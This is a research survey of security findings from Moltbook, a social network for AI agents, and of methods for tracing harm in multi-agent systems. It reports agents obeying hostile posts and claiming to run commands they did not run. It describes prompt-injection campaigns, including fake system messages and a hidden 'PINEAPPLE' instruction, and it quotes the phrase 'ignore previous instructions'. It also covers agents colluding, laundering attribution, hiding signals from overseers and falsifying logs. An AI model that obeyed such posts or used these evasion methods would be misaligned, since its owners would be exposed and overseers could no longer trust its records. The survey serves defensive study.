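Agents from thousands of different owners already interact on open platforms, where researchers can observe their behavior without choosing the participants or the attacks. This behavior is more realistic than behavior in a test, but harder to explain. Most of this research concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

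### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a discussion site that resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts. People can read the posts but are not supposed to take part. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the personal assistant used in the *AgentWorm* experiments.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Form Without Function* how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, and its owner claims the account by confirming an email address and posting on X. From then on, the agent fetches another file from Moltbook's server, every 30 minutes by default, and carries out the steps listed there, such as reading the feed.

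People can also post on platforms meant for agents, such as Moltbook, by writing a program that uses the same interface as the agents. In early February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to admit only machines, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can solve it by hand or with a language model. Before that, an unsecured database had exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, and anyone with a key could post as that agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every key.

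Meta bought Moltbook in March. In The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah describes a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". By 1 October, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 7.3 percent were verified and linked to an owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). In the magazine's sample, ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the posts between June and September, up from 6 percent for the ten busiest accounts in the early weeks. The share of posts about security and permissions doubled to 13.8 percent. Most studies cover only the first few weeks, before these changes.

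### Collecting the posts

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collector that requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and never posts anything itself. It can record up to about 36,000 posts a day, which was enough for a typical day in March or April. On 9 February, agents wrote 371,085 posts, and the researchers estimate that they captured fewer than a tenth. Comments are less complete. Only 24 percent of the posts that had received comments have any in the archive.

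Other teams wrote their own crawlers. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) paged through the three public feeds to the end and then fetched every post with its comments. They point out that this method misses private and deleted content, and posts that moderators removed may include some of the worst attacks.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed an early release of the Observatory archive that covered 27,269 agents. The table compares its results with those of three other studies.

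| Study | Length | What it classified | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Keywords and text patterns | 15,915 attacks, about 3% of items |
| 10a Labs | 17 days | 228,684 posts | A language model, with experts checking posts it called malicious | 18.28% toxic, manipulative or malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 2.5 million posts and comments, filtered from 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments | Similarity to 44,376 labelled posts | 27.6% toxic, manipulative or malicious |
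| Gautam and colleagues | 78 days | 2.6 million posts | 11 text patterns | 0.35% prompt injection |

### Why the rates differ

The studies count different things. Most of the 18.28 percent that 10a Labs reports are manipulative posts (12.88 percent of all posts), a category that includes excessive flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. The classifier and the human reviewers disagreed most often about this category, and the company warns that it may include too much. Only 1.48 percent of posts were malicious in the security sense, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords.

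Zerhoudi and colleagues used nearly the same categories but classed 7.2 percent of items as malicious. Their classifier may account for much of that figure. It places items in a space where similar ones lie close together, finds 20 typical points for each level of harm, and gives each new item the level of the nearest point. Rare levels have as many typical points as common ones, so the method probably overcounts rare levels. It may also classify some items by subject rather than intent, since it classed 48 percent of items about economics as malicious and only 0.2 percent of political ones as safe.

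Small error rates have a large effect when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 percent of posts are malicious, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The measured rate of malicious posts is then 5.9 percent, and only 15 percent of the flagged posts are malicious.

Searching for prompt injection with text patterns also flags warnings that quote the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and misses attacks in new wording. Zhang and colleagues include among their examples of prompt injection a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with working code to exploit it. They describe the post as both a bug report and an attack tutorial, which is not prompt injection in the usual sense.

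Duplicated posts can also change the totals. In the Observatory archive, 14.3 percent of posts repeat a title that the same agent had already used. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on 31 January, probably by one operator. The larger had 5,295 posts, 4,999 in one minute. The smaller had 1,884 posts, 1,018 in one minute, and included fake system messages with instructions for agents to upvote and follow accounts. If the overall count of harmful posts includes all the posts in both campaigns, leaving them out would lower the harmful share from 18.3 to 15.6 percent.

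The smaller campaign was a clear case of prompt injection, but most of its posts were apparently not classified as malicious, since the largest group of similar posts in the malicious category, a trading scam, had only about 200. Reclassifying the campaign as malicious would raise the malicious share from 1.5 to 2.3 percent, so one operator's posts on a single day can noticeably change the main results.

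Results also depend on the period sampled. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks made up 20 percent of content on the second day but soon settled at about 4 percent. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, and posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83 percent, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. The nine-day and seventeen-day samples both end before this change. Later that month, after Moltbook introduced new posting checks and encouraged agents to follow more accounts, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent.

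### Popularity that attackers may have faked

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts drew six times the engagement of normal ones, with an average score of 309 compared with 51. They conclude that the platform rewards attacks. But the four highest-scoring posts, all of them attacks, had about 2.8 million points between them. Since the study found at most 15,915 attack posts, these four must account for more than half of the attack posts' points. Without them, the average score for attack posts would be at most 136.

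The four scores are also suspect. Three of the posts came from the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that these three and one other account wrote 32 percent of all comments, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that scripts were running them together. A later release of the Observatory archive covers the same days but contains no score above 8,014, whereas the earlier analysis included a score of 730,718. Moltbook may have corrected the scores or removed the posts. The voting flaw, which allowed many votes at once, could explain the high scores.

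*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. The median number of upvotes per post would therefore be more informative than the average, which mostly reflects that top tenth.

Fake votes can do harm by moving a post up the feed. They might also influence what agents write. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards.

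### How much people steered the agents

A hostile post may come from an agent acting on its own, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person using the agent's account. Li tried to separate autonomous agents from steered ones by the timing of their posts. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours has a value near 0. Li classed accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced.

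Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this test, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. About 46,000 other accounts in the sample had posted too little to classify.

The test can mistake an autonomous agent for a steered one. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and each time decides at random, with probability p, whether to post. Its value is then

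√(1 − p).

If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts at random on one waking in eight, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of 0.94, even without any human involvement. The coefficient would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three quarters of its wakings. *Autoreflection* (2026) adds that agents may also wake off schedule to answer a mention, or fall silent because a laptop shuts down. Irregular timing is therefore only weak evidence of a human author, though very regular timing is good evidence of automation.

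Li checked the method mainly against the 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li infers that agents under close human control came back first.

The shutdown could have produced this result. An agent that posts every four hours for ten days, with one 44-hour gap in the middle, scores 1.17 and counts as human-influenced. Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, any regular agent that posted before and soon after it is likely to look irregular. In a window from 7 to 10 February, which contains no shutdown, 39.3 percent of accounts looked autonomous. Li also attributes a rise in regular posting just after the restart to autonomous agents returning before human-operated ones. This explanation contradicts the first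 interpretation.

Li traced six viral themes, including a lobster religion and calls to destroy humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify only four of the first posters by their timing. If 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time, so the finding is weak evidence that people invented the themes.

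Evidence from the timing of activity is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that owners were starting many sessions themselves. In the longer archive, Gautam and colleagues found posts spread almost evenly over the day, which suggests automation. Both findings may be right if agents became more automated over time. Exame found 651 comments containing what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. These comments show that a model was following instructions, but not who wrote them.

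Researchers also disagree about how many people are behind the agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71 percent of these accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many X accounts, as in a Sybil attack. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as identical posts or numbered names, in 13.7 percent of agents. One command for creating digital tokens appeared 2,411 times under 136 names.

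*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to text that looks agent-like because it didn't verify who wrote the text. That caution is right for claims about what agents do by themselves. 10a Labs argues that authorship matters much less for security, because a hostile instruction is equally dangerous to the agents that read it whether a person or a program posted it. This is true for measuring exposure, but authorship still matters when choosing a remedy, since retraining models won't stop a person from posting hostile instructions with a script.

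### Attacks in the field and in the laboratory

In the nine-day study, 31.9 percent of attacks used social engineering, which manipulates the target by persuasion or deception, and only 3.7 percent used prompt injection. The typical social engineering attack was a post urging agents to free themselves from human control. Laboratory researchers have concentrated on prompt injection and planted saboteurs, so they may seem to have studied the wrong attacks.

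Much of this gap may come from differences in labeling. The study's largest category, at 61.5 percent, was "API injection", which it counts separately from prompt injection. Gautam and colleagues treat commands addressed to Moltbook's interface as a sign of prompt injection. Counted together, the two categories make up 65 percent of the attacks. The match is only rough, because the two studies used different patterns and Gautam's team counted posts but not comments.

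A second scan by Zhang and colleagues also casts doubt on the 3.7 percent figure for prompt injection. It found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", whereas 3.7 percent of 15,915 attacks is only about 590. Although their study shows that attempts at persuasion were common, prompt injection may not have been rare.

They also call social engineering the most effective kind of attack, but base this on the popularity of posts. A post can be popular without making any agent do what the attacker wants. A rare attack that usually works may cause more harm than a common one that almost never does, so researchers shouldn't choose what to study by frequency alone.

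Some of the attacks that 10a Labs found closely resemble laboratory ones. One post invited agents to join a "hospital" project by running a single command that would have executed whatever program the attacker's server supplied. Another offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an outside server, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent. In both cases, as in the experiments with malicious web pages, the danger is that an agent will act on a stranger's text with its owner's permissions.

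Other differences are probably real. Floods of identical posts and faked votes were prominent on Moltbook but get little attention in laboratory research on agents. A forum has no shared project to sabotage, so we can't infer the risk of sabotage in working teams from its absence on Moltbook. Public posts are also unlikely to reveal attacks on one particular agent, because an attacker would more likely send these privately or put them on a page that the agent visits.

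### Leaked credentials in research data

Agents also posted secrets. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys, posted by 101 agents, although some may have been examples or fakes. Brach and colleagues also found passwords and seed phrases, the lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Researchers who copy and publish such posts can keep a secret available after its owner has deleted it.

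Brach and colleagues replaced each secret they detected with a label for its type, so others can study leaks without obtaining usable keys. Because software finds the secrets by their form, it will miss some, and they warn that their data may not be fully anonymous. Gautam and colleagues published posts unaltered to keep them useful for safety research. They say they collect no authentication tokens, but the 572 key-like strings come from an early release of their archive. They also argue that the data involve no human subjects, which is hard to defend when an agent posts its owner's password.

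Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested some of the keys by sending them to the services they belonged to. They confirmed none as valid and could not check several types. The test gave them a better idea of the danger than counting suspected keys would have. But it meant using other people's credentials without permission, and a working key could have given access to a private account. Reporting suspected keys to the service that issued them would be safer, because the service can check and cancel them without anyone logging in.

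### What agents did after reading

Zhang and colleagues classified the replies to attack posts and found that 4.9 percent complied, 7.5 percent warned or reported, and 17.0 percent treated the attack as a philosophical question. These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed, because an agent can claim to have run a command when it hasn't, as some did in live red-teaming, or run it without replying. 10a Labs states that it measured exposure, not compromise.

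One anonymous post contained a hidden instruction to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and a username, so any agent that obeyed would leave a public reply. Counting these replies gives the number of agents that obeyed, but not the proportion of readers that did, because the number of readers is unknown.

There is better evidence that agents obey Moltbook itself. In early March, Moltbook began telling agents, in its file of regular instructions, not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48 percent, though other changes at the time may have contributed. If the instructions caused even part of the drop, an attacker who took over the file could direct a large share of the agents. But this doesn't show how often agents obey strangers' posts, because the agents' owners had told them to follow Moltbook's file.

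Researchers could learn more by running their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied such agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions per agent. Researchers who run the agents can record everything they read and do. They could also hide hostile posts from a random half of the agents and compare the two groups' later actions. But research agents usually lack what makes an ordinary agent worth attacking, such as a real inbox or the ability to spend money.

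Researchers lack logs that connect each post an ordinary agent read with the commands it then ran, the messages it sent and the notes it saved. The logs would have to cover weeks, since an agent can store an instruction and act on it later. Moltbook can record which account requested a post, the company that runs the model can see the text the model received, and the owner's computer can record the commands. Researchers would need to combine all three records to find out whether a hostile post worked, but these records also contain the owner's private messages and files.

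## Tracing harm to the agents responsible

Even with complete logs, somebody has to work out which agent caused a given harm. A society needs this attribution to enforce its rules, whether by lowering a reputation score, revoking a key or holding an owner liable, and engineers need it to learn from incidents. The two purposes can call for different answers. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat look for the point where a repair would have stopped the harm, which may be an honest agent that trusted a forged page. Enforcement requires knowing who acted wrongly, with evidence strong enough for an accusation.

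### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose a research agent reads a malicious web page and summarises it for a planner, which saves the summary in shared memory. A week later, a purchasing agent retrieves the summary and pays a fraudulent supplier. The purchasing agent never read the page or any of its original wording, and no program crashed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

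Information also gets lost when agents rewrite it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model answered about 96 percent of factual questions correctly from the originals, but fewer than 60 percent after eight rewrites. The paper adds that attribution gets harder each time one agent delegates to another.

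Harm can pass between agents that exchange no messages. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from a clean copy of the software, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier work. Sometimes no single agent is responsible, as when the payroll and personnel agents each gave an answer that was harmless by itself, but the two answers together revealed a salary.

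### Logs and provenance graphs

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. To make this record hard to alter, agents can sign their messages, and each log entry can include a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later hash too.

Software can build a provenance graph from these entries. Its nodes are agents, messages, tool calls and memory entries, and its arrows show who wrote or read what. In the example above, an investigator would start at the payment and follow the arrows back through the note and the summary to the web page.

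The payment is hard to trace because a language model reads everything in its context before it acts, and any of those items may have influenced the decision to pay. If every agent reads 50 items before each action, there are up to 2,500 possible sources two steps back. *AgentTracer* (2026) narrows the search for prompt injections by comparing each tool call with the user's request. It marks the calls that don't serve that request and traces them back to the text where the hostile instruction entered. An injection that only tilts a price comparison towards one supplier would probably be harder to find this way, since the user did ask for a purchase.

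A signed statement can still be false, so even a perfect graph may lead to an agent that reported a false price but not show whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

A monitor can also flag members that behave unusually without waiting for harm, much as the control chart does for a whole society. When malicious members are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, as with malicious posts on Moltbook. For example, a society of 10,000 might have 100 malicious members and a detector that catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest members. The detector would flag 590 members, of whom only 95, or about 16 percent, are malicious. For half the flagged members to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1 percent. Alternatively, requiring a second alarm from an independent detector with the original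 error rates would raise the malicious share of flagged members from 16 to 78 percent. But two detectors that read the same messages are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The same detector is more useful after a known incident. If the provenance graph narrows the search to ten suspects, exactly one of them guilty, the detector has a 95 percent chance of flagging the culprit and flags an average of 0.45 of the nine honest agents, so about two thirds of its flags are correct. Investigators should therefore narrow the list of suspects before they look for odd behaviour.

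Patterns across many incidents can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks from a safety benchmark and found that 84.9 percent had arrived in responses from outside services. However, 84.6 percent of the benchmark's labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the finding does not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

### Replaying a run with one agent changed

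Counterfactual replay tests whether a single suspected act caused a harm. Investigators restore the society to its state just before the act and let it continue many times, with the act unchanged in some runs and altered in others. They might remove a message or replace the suspect with an honest agent. If the harm occurs in 18 of 20 unchanged runs and 3 of 20 altered ones, the act was very probably a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of evidence, because someone who only reads the transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it.

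They also found that a restored copy can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, restored each one five times and compared the copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers included it, all 24 matched. Investigators therefore have to compare copies with the original run as well as with each other. The test involved no language model and the final scores never changed, so it doesn't show how often this problem would mislead an investigation.

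If the agents run on a company's hosted model, exact replay may be impossible, and investigators can only compare how often each outcome occurs across repeated runs. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, add that changing one step often changes later messages, tool results and coordination, so different replays may point to different culprits. To capture the full effect of a malicious message, a replay must begin before the message arrived, since deleting it from an agent's history doesn't restore a file the agent has already erased in response.

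### Agents that back each other up

Replay can make a guilty agent look innocent if another agent would have taken its place. Suppose agent A leaks a file, and agent B has orders to leak it if A doesn't. When the investigator replays the events without A, B leaks the file, so A seems to have made no difference. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) calls this attribution laundering, in which attackers spread an act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them changes nothing.

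A causal model can handle this case. It is a set of equations that state how each event depends on others, and it lets the investigator hold some events fixed while changing another. Under a definition that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published in 2015, the investigator may hold events fixed only as they actually happened. B did nothing, so the investigator keeps B inactive and removes A. The file then stays secret, which makes A a cause. If both agents had leaked the file at the same time, B's leak would still expose it with A removed, so only the two together would count as a cause.

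Nobody has such equations for a society of language models. Sardianos and colleagues propose replaying the run instead, with some agents held to their recorded behaviour. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the search has to stop before trying them all, and they stress that failing to find a cause doesn't exonerate any agent.

### Dividing the blame

When several agents contributed, the Shapley value divides the outcome among them. The investigator adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the outcome when it joins. Take two messages that leak a secret only together, one sent by A and one by B. Write v for the harm a group causes, with 1 for a leak and 0 for none:

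v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0, v(A and B) = 1.

Whichever sender joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each sender half the blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) shows that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame that satisfies several desirable properties.

Now suppose that B sent its message only because a third agent, C, lied that the recipient had clearance. The leak then needed all three agents, so each gets a third of the blame, even though A and B did nothing dishonest. This happens because the calculation depends only on which agents were needed for the leak, not on what they knew. The result is useful for fixing the system, since B could have prevented the leak by checking C's claim. But it would be unfair to punish B on this basis unless B had good reason to doubt C.

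Sardianos and colleagues report causes and shares of responsibility separately from accountability, which they assign to agents' owners according to what each owner could have foreseen and controlled. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for LLM teams, uses a language model to judge whether a compromised agent is itself the source of the problem or was misled by a neighbour's message or a tool. Attackers could exploit any leniency towards misled agents by having one malicious agent send another a lie, which the second then pretends to believe.

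Shapley values also hide how the agents' actions combined. Sardianos and colleagues add a second measure, the synergy residual:

ρ = (harm averted by removing all agents − sum of the harm averted by removing each one alone) / harm averted by removing all agents.

For two agents, it separates cases that get the same Shapley values:

| Case | Averted without A | Averted without B | Averted without both | Shapley value of each | ρ |
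|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak needs both messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Either message is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

A value near 1 may indicate laundering. But a society that keeps spare agents for reliability would get the same value, and nobody has yet calibrated the measure. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the outcome for every combination of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, so replaying each one 20 times takes more than 20,000 runs.

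### How often automatic attribution is right

Because logs are long, researchers have tested whether language models can read them and identify the agent responsible for a failure. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset Who&When from 184 failures in 127 LLM teams. For each failure, human annotators marked the agent that made the decisive error and the step at which it occurred, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have led the team to succeed.

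*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures whose logs also contain what each agent read. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to pick the decisive step from the internal states of a language model that processes the log. The paper also tested the network on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures created by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error.

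| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in the paper that introduced it | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, ReCast, automatically assembled teams | Not reported | 45.4% |
| Who&When, ReCast, hand-built teams | Not reported | 33.3% |
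| Who&When Pro, ReCast | Not reported | 91.4% |

Full logs made a large difference, but rerunning the system from the suspected step helped with only about seven more of the 220 failures, which could be chance. The TraceElephant figures are for an investigator who knows the correct answer to the team's task. Without that answer, accuracy with full logs fell to 59.1 percent for identifying the agent responsible and 26.1 percent for identifying the step.

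ReCast's 91.4 percent on Who&When Pro is less impressive than it looks, because the failures there are much easier to trace than those from Who&When's hand-built teams. Random guessing scores 26 percent on Who&When Pro and 6 percent on the hand-built teams. ReCast had also trained on other failures from Who&When Pro, and may have learned to recognise how its makers insert errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, found the right step in 64 percent of the Who&When Pro failures and 19 percent of those from hand-built teams. An attacker's sabotage is unlikely to resemble ReCast's training data as closely as the test failures do.

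The labels are uncertain. TraceElephant's annotators initially had agreement scores of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that more than one step can reasonably count as responsible. When an agent was supposed to catch another agent's error and missed it, TraceElephant's labels assign responsibility to the agent that missed the error, not the one that made it. This rule suits engineers who want to repair a team, but if a saboteur's lie got past an honest reviewer, a system that followed the rule perfectly would name the reviewer instead of the saboteur.

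### Attackers who expect an investigation

No agent in these datasets tries to hide what it did. Honest failures are easier to trace than concealed attacks because an agent that makes a mistake has no reason to remove the evidence, while a malicious agent can give innocent explanations, act through others or wait until the logs have expired. Accuracy on honest failures therefore probably overestimates accuracy on concealed attacks.

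Xia and colleagues argue instead that attacks often leave detectable traces, while ordinary failures grow out of small missteps with no clear origin. They cite the poor performance of tools for tracing poisoned data when applied to ordinary failures. This shows that the tools don't transfer, but not which problem is harder. An attack that contains an odd instruction may well be easier to find than a gradual misunderstanding, unless the attacker has planned for an investigation.

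Investigators who find the agent responsible may still need to find its operator. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to judge from two conversations whether the agents had the same system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an agent. A match would suggest that two scam bots have the same operator, though unrelated people may copy the same public prompt. An operator can also write a different prompt for each agent.

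An overseer who reads every message still cannot distinguish some hidden coordination from ordinary messages. Rewording all messages to destroy hidden signals is a poor solution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that when researchers tried this with a team of agents that writes computer games, fully successful attempts fell from 15 out of 50 to 4 or fewer, and some hidden channels survived.

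Some security therefore has to come from limits on what members can do. If no agent can pay out more than 100 euros a day without a person's approval, ten colluding agents can steal at most 1,000 euros a day, whatever their messages contain. If attackers can create extra identities, the limit has to apply to each owner instead of each agent. The limit also delays large payments by honest members.

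### When members falsify the record

All these methods depend on the record, and in an agent society "the record is produced by the suspects", as Sardianos and colleagues put it. They propose that separate programs, which the agents can't influence, record every model call, tool call, message, memory entry and delegation. These programs number their entries so that a deletion leaves a gap, and continuously publish fingerprints of the log so that later changes are visible. An agent's own explanation of its behaviour doesn't count as evidence of a cause.

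Nobody has yet tested this design as a working system. It can't record what passes through unmonitored channels. It also offers little protection if the organisation that runs the recording programs is malicious, because that organisation can write a false history that is consistent from the start. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore name an owner as responsible only if replays support the claim and independent recorders in different organisations confirm it. Those organisations would have to agree to cooperate before the incident and keep their logs long enough. EU law sets a minimum of six months for high-risk AI systems, which is short compared with how long intruders can stay hidden.

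Comparing agents' records can show that one of them lied without showing which one. Suppose A's log shows that it warned B about a fraud, and B's log contains no warning. Either A invented the message or B deleted it. A signature proves that A wrote the warning, but not that A sent it in time. An independent relay that records all messages could settle the dispute, unless it colludes with A or B. If up to f relays may lie, having 2f + 1 relays that each receive every message guarantees an honest majority. But in an open population, nobody knows f, and one attacker may run several relays under different names.

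Researchers could study the problem by planting attackers who know how the investigation works and control part of the logs. They would need to count both the culprits who escape and the honest agents who are blamed, since an attacker who can forge evidence may prefer to frame a competitor. The field still lacks a bound on these two errors for a given number of dishonest recorders, and such a bound would have to hold even when the attackers choose which entries to falsify.
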